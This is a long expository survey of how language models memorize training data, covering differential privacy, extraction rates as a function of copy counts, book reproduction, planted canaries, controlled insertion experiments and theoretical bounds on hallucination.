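Memorizing rare examples can also prevent a model from learning the rule behind them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal's shape. The classifier first relies on the background, which gives the right answer for most photographs but not for a cow on sand.

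If the exceptions have no details that identify them individually, the classifier can fit them only by learning the animal's shape, and it then does well on new photographs. If they do have such details, it can use them to memorize each exception and keep using the background for everything else. Its training loss then falls to nearly zero, leaving no training pressure to learn the shape. Bayat et al. prove this memorization result for a linear classifier with a very large dataset and many example-specific features. The classifier labels every training example correctly but labels new examples by their background, even if the background matches the animal in only slightly more than half of the training data.

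Bayat et al. found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. Birds on the wrong background had higher memorization scores. Under ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 72.6 per cent. They then trained a classifier with a loss that gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.1 per cent, while average accuracy fell to 90.4 per cent. Memorization scores also fell, but because the method reweights examples, less memorization may not be the only reason for the gain.

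This result is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. The shortcut would usually work on such examples, but Bayat et al. test on data where it fails half the time. The theorem also requires memorization only where the learner can't infer the label from other examples. The exceptions in Bayat et al. follow a common rule, since a cow on sand is still shaped like a cow, so a learner could infer their labels.

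The rule about passwords could fail in the same way. Suppose nearly all the training stories about stray logins use the word "password", but one is about an access key instead. A model could fit every story without learning the rule, by learning to report whatever the text calls a password and storing the access-key story as an exception. It could then still use the next access key it finds.

### How differential privacy affects rare examples

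Differential privacy is the strictest form of suppression, because it limits the effect of every example on the finished model. For any result of training, such as a model that recites Mara Quill's phone number, it guarantees that

Pr[result with the example] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee therefore puts a ceiling on leave-one-out memorization.

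Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples. An example's gradient is the list of parameter changes that would reduce its loss fastest. Private training computes each example's gradient separately, shrinks (or "clips") any that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how this affects a small group. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Their private training clipped gradients to a length of 1, which would reduce a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size but one of length 3 only to a third. A batch of 256 images contained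 two or three 8s and more than 25 of a typical common digit. Because the same noise was added for all the digits, it was much more likely to drown out the 8s' contribution.

The classifier recognized 97 per cent of the 8s without private training, 93 per cent with clipping alone, and 77 per cent with clipping and noise at an ε of about 6. For the digit 2, accuracy fell only from 99 to 98 per cent. But 500 images of an 8 are far from singletons, and Feldman's theorem doesn't require a model to memorize any of them. Private training made it harder to learn a pattern that hundreds of examples shared, so the resulting drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the value of memorization.

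Group size does not fully determine how much accuracy a group loses under private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private classifier for photographs of plants and animals did well on reptiles, although there were relatively few of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment where well-represented classes lost 7 points of accuracy and an under-represented class lost 68, but in two other datasets the smaller group did not always lose more. Upsampling the rare group, a common remedy for imbalance, is hard to combine with private training because each extra appearance of an example gives it more influence than the privacy guarantee allows for.

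Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a small language model on Reddit posts. The private version predicted the next word about as accurately overall as the ordinary one, but it used a narrower range of words and did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies. This loss barely lowered average accuracy because popular words account for most correct predictions.

### What private language models lose and gain

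*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The researchers chose the batch size and number of training steps by extending *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the trade-off between computing power, privacy and performance. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens because large batches reduce the effect of the noise that differential privacy adds. The privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and applies to each sequence.

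For a seven-digit phone number that a model would otherwise guess once in ten million tries, an ε of 2 limits the chance of recitation to about seven in ten million. This limit covers repeated passes over the same sequence (VaultGemma trained on the average sequence about four times), but not separate copies of a text. Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate units of privacy, so each extra copy multiplies the limit by e², or about 7.4. With seven copies, the highest number of times they sampled any document, the limit rises to about 12 per cent. With nine, the guarantee no longer rules out a model that always recites the number. These limits are worst cases, not predictions, but they mean that a text's exposure count matters even under formal privacy. Because the limit loosens as more sequences share the same information, a model can also learn a rule that appears in hundreds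 of separate stories.

VaultGemma's developers detected no training passages reproduced in its output. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some passages. The next table compares VaultGemma's performance with that of two non-private models, Gemma 3 at the same size and GPT-2 from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote encyclopedia articles and another model checked each claim against the original article.

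| Test (per cent) | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions answered correctly | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma lost the most on trivia, where the answers are often specific facts that a model can't work out. It did no better than GPT-2 on the Wikipedia science articles, even though it had probably trained on them and GPT-2's training ended before they were written. Gemma 3 differed from VaultGemma in its newer training recipe as well as in privacy. Ramesh and colleagues found similar gaps with Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data mixture but has twice as many parameters.

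A model trained with differential privacy may make false claims about facts it has failed to learn, rather than leave them out. Ramesh et al. fine-tuned an older model on new Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, and found that private training spread the probability of the next word over more candidates, many of them wrong. Among the more accurate articles, human annotators found support in the source for 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the private model's (ε = 16).

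They also controlled the exposure count directly by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, that appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, or 15 times in all. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at an ε of 13 or below it learned nothing even at that count. A GPT-2 model trained from random parameters needed 450 exposures at an ε of 1,311, which offers almost no privacy, and learned nothing at stricter settings.

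These thresholds come from only five facts at each frequency, and they don't transfer to other models at the same ε. VaultGemma had a much stricter ε of 2 and still answered 11 per cent of the trivia questions. Its batches held half a million sequences, so a fact that occurred in many of them could stand out from noise that would have hidden it in a small dataset.

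## What released models reproduce and recall

Ordinary pretraining adds no noise, and the developers of a released model seldom choose how often a particular text appears in its data. When developers publish the corpus, researchers can count the copies of a passage in it and test whether the finished model reproduces that passage.

### How extraction rises with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues measured this relation in 2022 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, code and web text. A random sample of 50,000 passages would have contained almost no heavily repeated ones, so the researchers grouped passages by number of copies and sampled from each group. Passages in one group of 1,000 appeared 6 to 8 times each, those in another appeared 724 to 861 times, and the groups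 together covered the range from 2 to about 900 copies.

The share of passages that a model could complete rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 5 copies to 50 therefore adds as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500, so each further copy adds less than the one before. The models completed a small share of the passages that had only a few copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same diminishing returns in an experiment that controlled the number of repetitions.

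Memorization also rose log-linearly with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after a 450-token prompt. These rates come from a sample chosen to over-represent duplicated text. Carlini et al. estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 per cent of the Pile as a whole.

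Larger models don't always recall more. In *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, Dang and Mohaisen (2025) tested Pythia, another family of open models, on famous quotations. The share that a model could complete fell from 76 per cent at 410 million parameters to 46 per cent at 12 billion. They call the analysis preliminary and suggest that completion tests may not reflect everything a model retains.

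*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives newer figures for three models with public training data. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of Danish and English. OLMo 3 32B is larger and was trained mostly on web text. The researchers took 1,000 documents from each corpus, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, and sampled ten continuations. The table shows the percentage of continuations that matched the document's next 50 tokens, with the number of documents in brackets.

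| Model and corpus | 1 copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9 (938) | 1.1 (36) | 48.5 (26) |
| DFM Decoder, English | 0.8 (938) | 0.6 (36) | 45.0 (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6 (941) | 4.4 (57) | 100.0 (2) |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.2 (86) | 0.9 (703) | 2.8 (211) |

Some of these cells contain very few documents, and the 100 per cent is based on only two. But the gap between Comma and OLMo 3 in the last column is too wide to be due to sampling chance. Exposure share probably explains part of it. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so it made more than four passes on average, and a text with ten copies had more than forty exposures. OLMo 3 made roughly one pass over about 6 trillion tokens, so the same ten copies made up about 13 times as large a share of Comma's training as of OLMo 3's. The top group also has no upper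 limit, so Comma's 26 documents may have had far more copies than OLMo 3's 211.

The table counts only continuations of the document that supplied the prompt. Barmina and colleagues also searched the whole corpus and found that 9 to 14 per cent of the continuations contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from some training document. For Comma the figure was 13.6 per cent, and in more than a third of those cases the first 50 tokens of the match occurred only once in the corpus.

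Fewer than 1 per cent of outputs contained such a copied span when the prompts were everyday sentences. When OLMo 3 was given no prompt, 41 per cent of its outputs contained one, mostly code and coding exercises. All three models are base models, with no post-training, so these rates may not apply to chat assistants.

### Telling memorized text from predictable text

Some correct completions are only good guesses, like those GPT-2 made for passages from the Pile. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use texts too new to be in the training data to estimate how often such guesses succeed. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period of OLMo 2 32B, the predecessor of OLMo 3, and 5,000 from articles dated after that period.

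When the test required only the next 10 tokens, the model completed about 7.5 per cent of the older passages and 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was just good prediction. When the test required 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74 per cent of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which was later found to contain text from the training data. For encyclopedia prose, the 50-token matches in the other studies are therefore fairly safe evidence of memorization.

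Code is more predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B produced near-copies of 1.6 per cent of the Python functions in one collection, and a reference model did so for 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of the functions had near-copies from OLMo 3 but not from the reference model.

### Whole books

To test a single book, Cooper and colleagues paired it with a newer book by the same author. They moved a window through both books, giving 50 tokens at a time to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and calculating the probability of the next 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for calling a passage of the older one memorized. Before running the test, they removed quotations from the newer books because some came from texts the model had almost certainly trained on, such as Poe's "The Raven", which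 a recent *Hunger Games* novel quotes repeatedly.

By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays. Only one window passed in a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. All four books were in the model's training data, so inclusion alone is not enough to make a model memorize much of a book.

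Much of what passes this test would never appear in practice. The thresholds lie between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are this low because a novel has so many possible continuations that even a tiny probability can be far above what prediction alone would give. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would produce 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper et al. therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the threshold and the model can also produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

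Commercial models can reproduce books too, despite safeguards against it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. In single runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel, it recovered 95.8 per cent of the text nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 yielded 4.0 per cent and then refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

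*Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of the book. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to memorize heavily, so they would probably have recovered less from books chosen at random.

Famous novels appear online many times as full copies, excerpts and quotations, which would fit the relation Carlini et al. found between copy counts and extraction. The book experiments can't test whether this repetition explains their extraction rates, because the researchers had no copy counts to compare with them.

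### Recited and recollected passages

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorized passages into three kinds. A recited passage has more than five copies in the training data. A reconstructed passage follows a template, such as a counting sequence, that the model can continue without having stored the passage. A recollected passage has five copies or fewer and follows no such template. Most verbatim memorization is recitation. Recollection is harder to explain because the model memorized the passage after so few exposures.

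Many recollected passages in ordinary language are legal or liturgical, the sort of text one would expect to find all over the web. Software that counts token sequences might miss copies in which the same words were split into tokens differently. However, among candidates for recollection, passages with more copies of the same text were no more likely to be memorized, so hidden exact copies don't seem to explain the memorization. A count of exact matches would still miss versions that differ by a few words, such as two translations of a psalm.

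In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues examined how the two kinds of memory develop in Pythia models. They took 32 recited and 32 recollected passages, plus two control groups of 32 passages each that had similar numbers of copies but that the model could not complete. At saved points in training, they simulated how one more exposure to a passage would change the model's parameters. They then compared the direction of that change with the direction that would lower the loss on the passage. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if the change has no effect on the loss, and negative if the change makes the model worse at predicting the passage. Even an exposure to the passage itself scores below 1, because the training algorithm rescales the change to each parameter.

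In the model with one billion parameters, the average alignment of a passage with its own exposure was:

| Group | Alignment through most of training |
|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Recollected | about 0.25 |
| Controls | about 0.18 |

An exposure moved the model towards a recited passage about twice as directly as towards a control passage. From early in training, updates from other texts pushed the model away from the recited passages, and this push grew stronger until the end. Weight decay, a routine shrinking of all parameters, also worked against the recited passages. For recollected passages, the average alignment with other texts stayed near zero. Eichin et al. conclude that a recited passage needs many copies because each new one repairs damage done by other data, while a recollected passage survives because other data leave it largely undisturbed.

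This would help explain why the models in Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* study did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. It also fits the modest forgetting in DFM Decoder. After training on 30 billion further tokens, a third of them from Comma's original corpus, DFM Decoder produced a long English match in 11.4 per cent of its outputs, compared with 13.6 per cent for Comma.

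The account is less complete for rare text. Other training data didn't disturb the control passages either, yet the model never memorized them, so a lack of interference can't explain why it memorized some rare passages and not others. The difference of 0.07 in alignment with their own exposures may be part of the reason, but the study doesn't explain why some rare passages have higher alignment. The duplicated controls had many copies but no strong push against them, so duplication alone doesn't cause the push. It may arise partly because the model has memorized the passage.

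The method also has limits, since the simulated updates leave out the training algorithm's momentum term and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Still, the measurements improved predictions of which of the 128 passages the one-billion-parameter model would memorize by step 10,000. Accuracy was 90.6 per cent using the measurements and the loss together, compared with 84.4 per cent using the loss alone.

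### Recall of rare facts

A model can know a fact without reciting any sentence that states it, so the relevant count for facts is the number of documents that mention them. Kandpal et al. (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question correlates strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity, as Smith, Shock et al. (2026) recount in *Predictable Confabulations*. Kandpal et al. also found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Li (2026) has since tested this trend on many more models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

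Smith and colleagues combined the two influences in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. A verification service checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and a language model judged its relevance. The resulting quality score runs from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

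quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, and σ is a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for rural school dropout, which has 32. Increasing the number of works on a topic tenfold has about the same effect as doubling the number of parameters.

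The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in quality, with model size contributing 42 percentage points and topic frequency 18. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Where quality was lowest, models filled in a template instead of recalling real references. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were the same book with different years of publication.

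S is only a stand-in for an exposure count, since Smith et al. had no access to the training data. It also measures two things, because a topic with more papers is discussed more but also has more papers to learn. Since a model could cite any ten works on a topic, the scores mostly reflect the best-known ones. One of the researchers co-founded the verification service, though the service never accepted a fabricated reference in a check against 301 human ratings.

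Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The effect was largest for the middle tiers, because even small models answered most of the easiest questions and even large ones failed most of the hardest. Some of this pattern results from the test's design, since Li assigned questions to tiers by checking which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

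Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no measurably larger share of the facts than older models of the same size. This finding depends less on the tiers. Models of a given size became much better at reasoning over that period, but apparently not at storing rare facts.

### The floor under false statements

When a model lacks a fact, it may invent one. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text must sometimes invent facts, even if it has stored all its training data and the data contain no errors. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on a particular day, which can't be worked out from other facts.

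Suppose a million training documents each report one lunch, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that appears in no other document. If someone removed one document at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that no remaining document reported its lunch. By the same reasoning, about 20 per cent of new documents from the same source will report lunches that are not in the training data. This method, called Good–Turing estimation, uses the facts stated only once to estimate how much is missing from the data.

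A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, about that common in real text. About 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output must therefore be lunches outside its training data, and the model cannot distinguish the real ones from the merely plausible ones. If there are a trillion plausible combinations of person, food, place and day, and only two million real lunches, nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

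The simplest version of the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

false statements ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. In the example, the third term is 0.0006 and the last is 0.007. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, at least 14 per cent of its statements about lunches are false.

The third term matters more when there are fewer ways to be wrong. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the floor disappears. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a different argument that does cover birthdays. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. They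 then test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random false ones, and prove that

false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that cut-off. Suppose 20 per cent of birthday statements concern people who are missing from the training data. A classifier that rejects every date for these people misses 20 per cent of the valid half of the test, which is 10 per cent of the whole. Doubling that gives 20 per cent, and |V|/|E| takes away only about 0.3 points. Kalai and colleagues accordingly expect that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, a base model will be wrong about at least 20 per cent of them. Their analysis also covers models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know".

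The theorem is compatible with the model getting once-stated facts right. If one document gives Mara Quill's phone number, the model may well recite it correctly. The false statements come from gaps in the training data, such as the phone numbers of people who appear in no document. The singletons are used to estimate the size of those gaps.

A model can also avoid the floor by giving up calibration. A model that only repeats accurate training documents never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to the 20 per cent of lunches missing from them. Its miscalibration is about 0.2, which cancels the singleton share. A model that always replies "I don't know" avoids errors in a similar way. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training makes a comparable trade when it reduces both false statements and calibration, as it did in GPT-4. *Innovation* (2026) derives a related bound from how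 often a model makes statements outside its training data. If few of the statements it could make there are true, nearly all of those it does make are false.

The original theorem also assumes that documents are independent draws from one source, that each states at most one such fact, and that no missing fact is far more likely than the others. Deduplication violates the first assumption. If it reduces a hundred copies of one report to a single copy, the fact in that report becomes a singleton, even though the corpus is missing the same facts as before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) presents the bound as a way to estimate false statements from simple statistics of the training data, but those statistics could be misleading after deduplication.

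That floor does not apply to facts that appear several times or follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles are mentioned in several places, so invented references must have another cause, possibly limited capacity. This is consistent with Smith et al., who found that larger models gave better references on the same topics.

### What natural counts leave open

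In a real corpus, the number of copies correlates with the kind of text. Passages with hundreds of copies are mostly licences, templates and code, which are more regular than a private email, so some of the rise in extraction may be due to the kind of text rather than the number of copies. Carlini et al. compared their results with those of a second model, and Cooper et al. tested the same model on newer texts. Both methods account for passages that any good model could predict, but not for passages that are unusually easy to memorize after one exposure. The same problem affects facts, because a topic with a million papers differs from one with 32 in more than frequency. Only experiments that assign the number of copies at random can separate the effect of frequency from these other differences.

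The counts are often too low because they miss near-duplicates. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in 2024 that a near-duplicate contributes about 80% as much to memorization as an exact copy, according to a summary in *Merlin* (2026). At that rate, a passage with one exact copy and ten near-duplicates would be memorized as if it had nine exact copies, but a search for exact matches would find only one. Some passages in Barmina and colleagues' one-copy column may have uncounted near-duplicates, which would make single exposures look more effective than they are.

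Extraction tests, however, underestimate what a model has stored. Longer prompts nearly doubled the completion rate in GPT-Neo. For Comma, the chance of seeing at least one long match rose from 13.6 per cent with one continuation to 35.9 per cent with ten. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, states that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized the text. Tests of factual recall have a similar weakness. In Li's test, a refusal earned no points, and several later Claude models scored below earlier ones, probably because they declined to answer more often.

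A failed extraction is even less informative for the rule about passwords. A model that can't complete any training story about a stray password may have ignored all the stories, or it may have learned from them to report stray passwords without memorizing the wording of any one story.

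## Experiments that insert text a known number of times

Researchers who build a training corpus can control how often each text appears in it. They take texts that the corpus doesn't already contain and randomly choose how many copies of each to insert, with some texts left out. A licence is then as likely to be inserted 64 times as a private letter, so with enough texts, the 64-copy and one-copy groups contain a similar mix of material. If the model reproduces more of the 64-copy group, the additional copies are the reason. Researchers use the omitted texts to measure how well the model predicts such material without having trained on it.

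These experiments require newly trained models, which are far smaller than commercial ones.

### Secrets planted in small models

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random secrets, called canaries, in training data. In one test they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on it. When they gave the network the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it supplied the rest. The network was too small to store all the news articles word for word, and they stopped training before its performance on unseen text began to worsen, so neither spare capacity nor overfitting explains the result. The sentence occurred once in the corpus, but such networks usually train for several passes over their data, so this one was probably exposed to it more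 than once.

Carlini and colleagues named their measure of memorization "exposure", which is easy to confuse with an exposure count. It is based on a ranking. The tester lists every value that the secret could have had, sorts the list by how probable the model finds each value, and notes the position r of the true secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same measure, defines it as

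exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂ r

Mara Quill's seven-digit number has ten million possible values. The true number has an exposure of 13.3 if the model ranks it 1,000th among them, and 23.3, the maximum, if the model ranks it first. A number that never appeared in the training data would score about 1.4 on average. Exposure detects memorization too weak to show up in a completion test, but the model might not output the number even if it ranks it first.

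In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different training settings. They could extract from one model a canary that occurred nine times, while the other model memorized canaries less strongly. Even in this early work, the number of copies needed for extraction depended on how the model was trained.

### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues applied the method to a set of modern language models called Hubble. For each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), they trained one standard model on the plain corpus and one on the same corpus with texts inserted. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, but used only some of these counts for smaller datasets. The insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one,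 and they did not affect the models' general ability.

Because one model trains on thousands of inserted texts, a heavily repeated text might change how well the model memorizes another. To check, the researchers trained three more models, each with only one broad type of insertion: copyright material, personal information or test questions. These models gave the same results as the model with all three types.

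Random assignment failed in one dataset of questions about sentences with omitted words. The models with insertions got more than half of the zero-copy questions right, while the standard models got almost none. Many of the questions shared a first sentence, and random assignment had put some of them in the zero-copy group and others in groups with many copies. The models with insertions had therefore trained on near-duplicates of questions that were supposed to be new. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use this dataset to study dilution.

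One of their tests measures how well the loss on a text indicates whether it was in the training data. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table lists the scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
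|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions, 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Test questions, 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model's scores after 16 copies were close to the smaller model's after 64, and higher on test questions. After one copy, even the larger model's scores were hard to tell from chance. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had trained on none of these texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on the same one-copy groups.

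The number of copies a model needs to memorize a passage depends on how memorization is measured, because exact recitation takes more copies than a detectable change in loss. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but the rate of word-for-word continuation began to rise only at 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues also compared how well models memorized passages from popular and obscure books at equal numbers of copies. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only a slight one. They had expected the model to memorize popular books better because other web pages discuss them more. The results suggest that when a released model recites a famous novel, copies and excerpts of the text matter more than discussion of it. However, the passages were short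 and the measures basic, so the experiment could have missed a subtler effect.

### Long passages and their position

A second experiment with assigned counts tested much longer texts. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models on 83 billion tokens, 98 per cent from educational web text and the rest from out-of-copyright books. For each of several counts from 1 to 128, they chose 500 book excerpts of 8,192 tokens and repeated each one that many times. They then prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt.

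With fewer than eight copies in the training data, no model continued any excerpt correctly for 50 tokens. With eight copies, the 8-billion-parameter model did so for two of the 500 excerpts, and the smaller models for none. With 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model continued 248 of the 500 excerpts without an error for 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words. The 1-billion-parameter model's longest exact continuation with 128 copies was 7,000 tokens, for one excerpt.

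These rates depend heavily on where in the excerpt the prompt comes from. Each excerpt filled the model's context window, the text it processes at once, so every copy began at the same position. When Xu and colleagues took the prompt from further into the excerpt, recall dropped sharply, and longer prompts only partly restored it. Moving book text deeper into the window during training also made it harder to extract. In an ordinary corpus, identical copies would start at different places in the window, so 128 of them may lead to less recall than 128 aligned copies. A test that prompts only with openings can also miss text that the model would continue from a different starting point.

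### Dilution, timing and forgetting

Spreading the same number of copies through more training data reduced memorization in the Hubble models, and it also widened the gaps between copies. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 updates in the run on 100 billion tokens, and about once every 15,000 in the run on 500 billion.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports a similar effect for benchmark questions. A question that appeared 12 times could stop having a significant effect on accuracy if the model trained on enough other data. The researchers conclude that forgetting depends on new data, not merely on more training steps.

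Wei and colleagues infer that memorization depends on how many copies of a text there are relative to the size of the corpus. A stricter test would put five times as many copies in the larger corpus and check whether memorization is the same. For some narrow behaviours, such as responses to a planted trigger phrase, the number of copies seems to matter more than their share of the corpus.

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. Memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted and declined afterwards, so texts inserted only in the first quarter were no longer memorized by the end of training. A model trained on the texts only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on copies spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues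 therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training.

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) had already reported the same decline. In its experiments, language models forgot planted canaries at every repeat count tested. A speech recognizer trained on canaries repeated 20 times showed much weaker traces of them 10,000 steps after the last copy appeared in training.

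Late copies may be remembered better both because the model has less time to forget them and because a model that already predicts language well seems to need fewer exposures to store a new text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted new passages into the continued training of Pythia models saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. When passages appeared at the same frequency and for the same number of occurrences, the models saved later memorized longer stretches, even if the tokens had been shuffled into nonsense. In the Hubble runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell to a tenth of its peak, so late training may have done less to overwrite what the model had just learned.

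The Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on fewer tokens, even though they were better language models, which should have made them memorize more easily. Eichin and colleagues found that much of Pythia's memorization arises very early in pretraining, but highly repeated passages keep appearing during training, which helps the model retain them.

### Recovering personal details

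The invented biographies in Hubble each state a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and an identification code. Wei and colleagues simulated attackers who knew different amounts of a biography. When the training data contained only 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of it could almost always recover a missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the easiest version of the test, the model was given the text before and after the missing detail and chose from ten candidates, or fifteen for email addresses.

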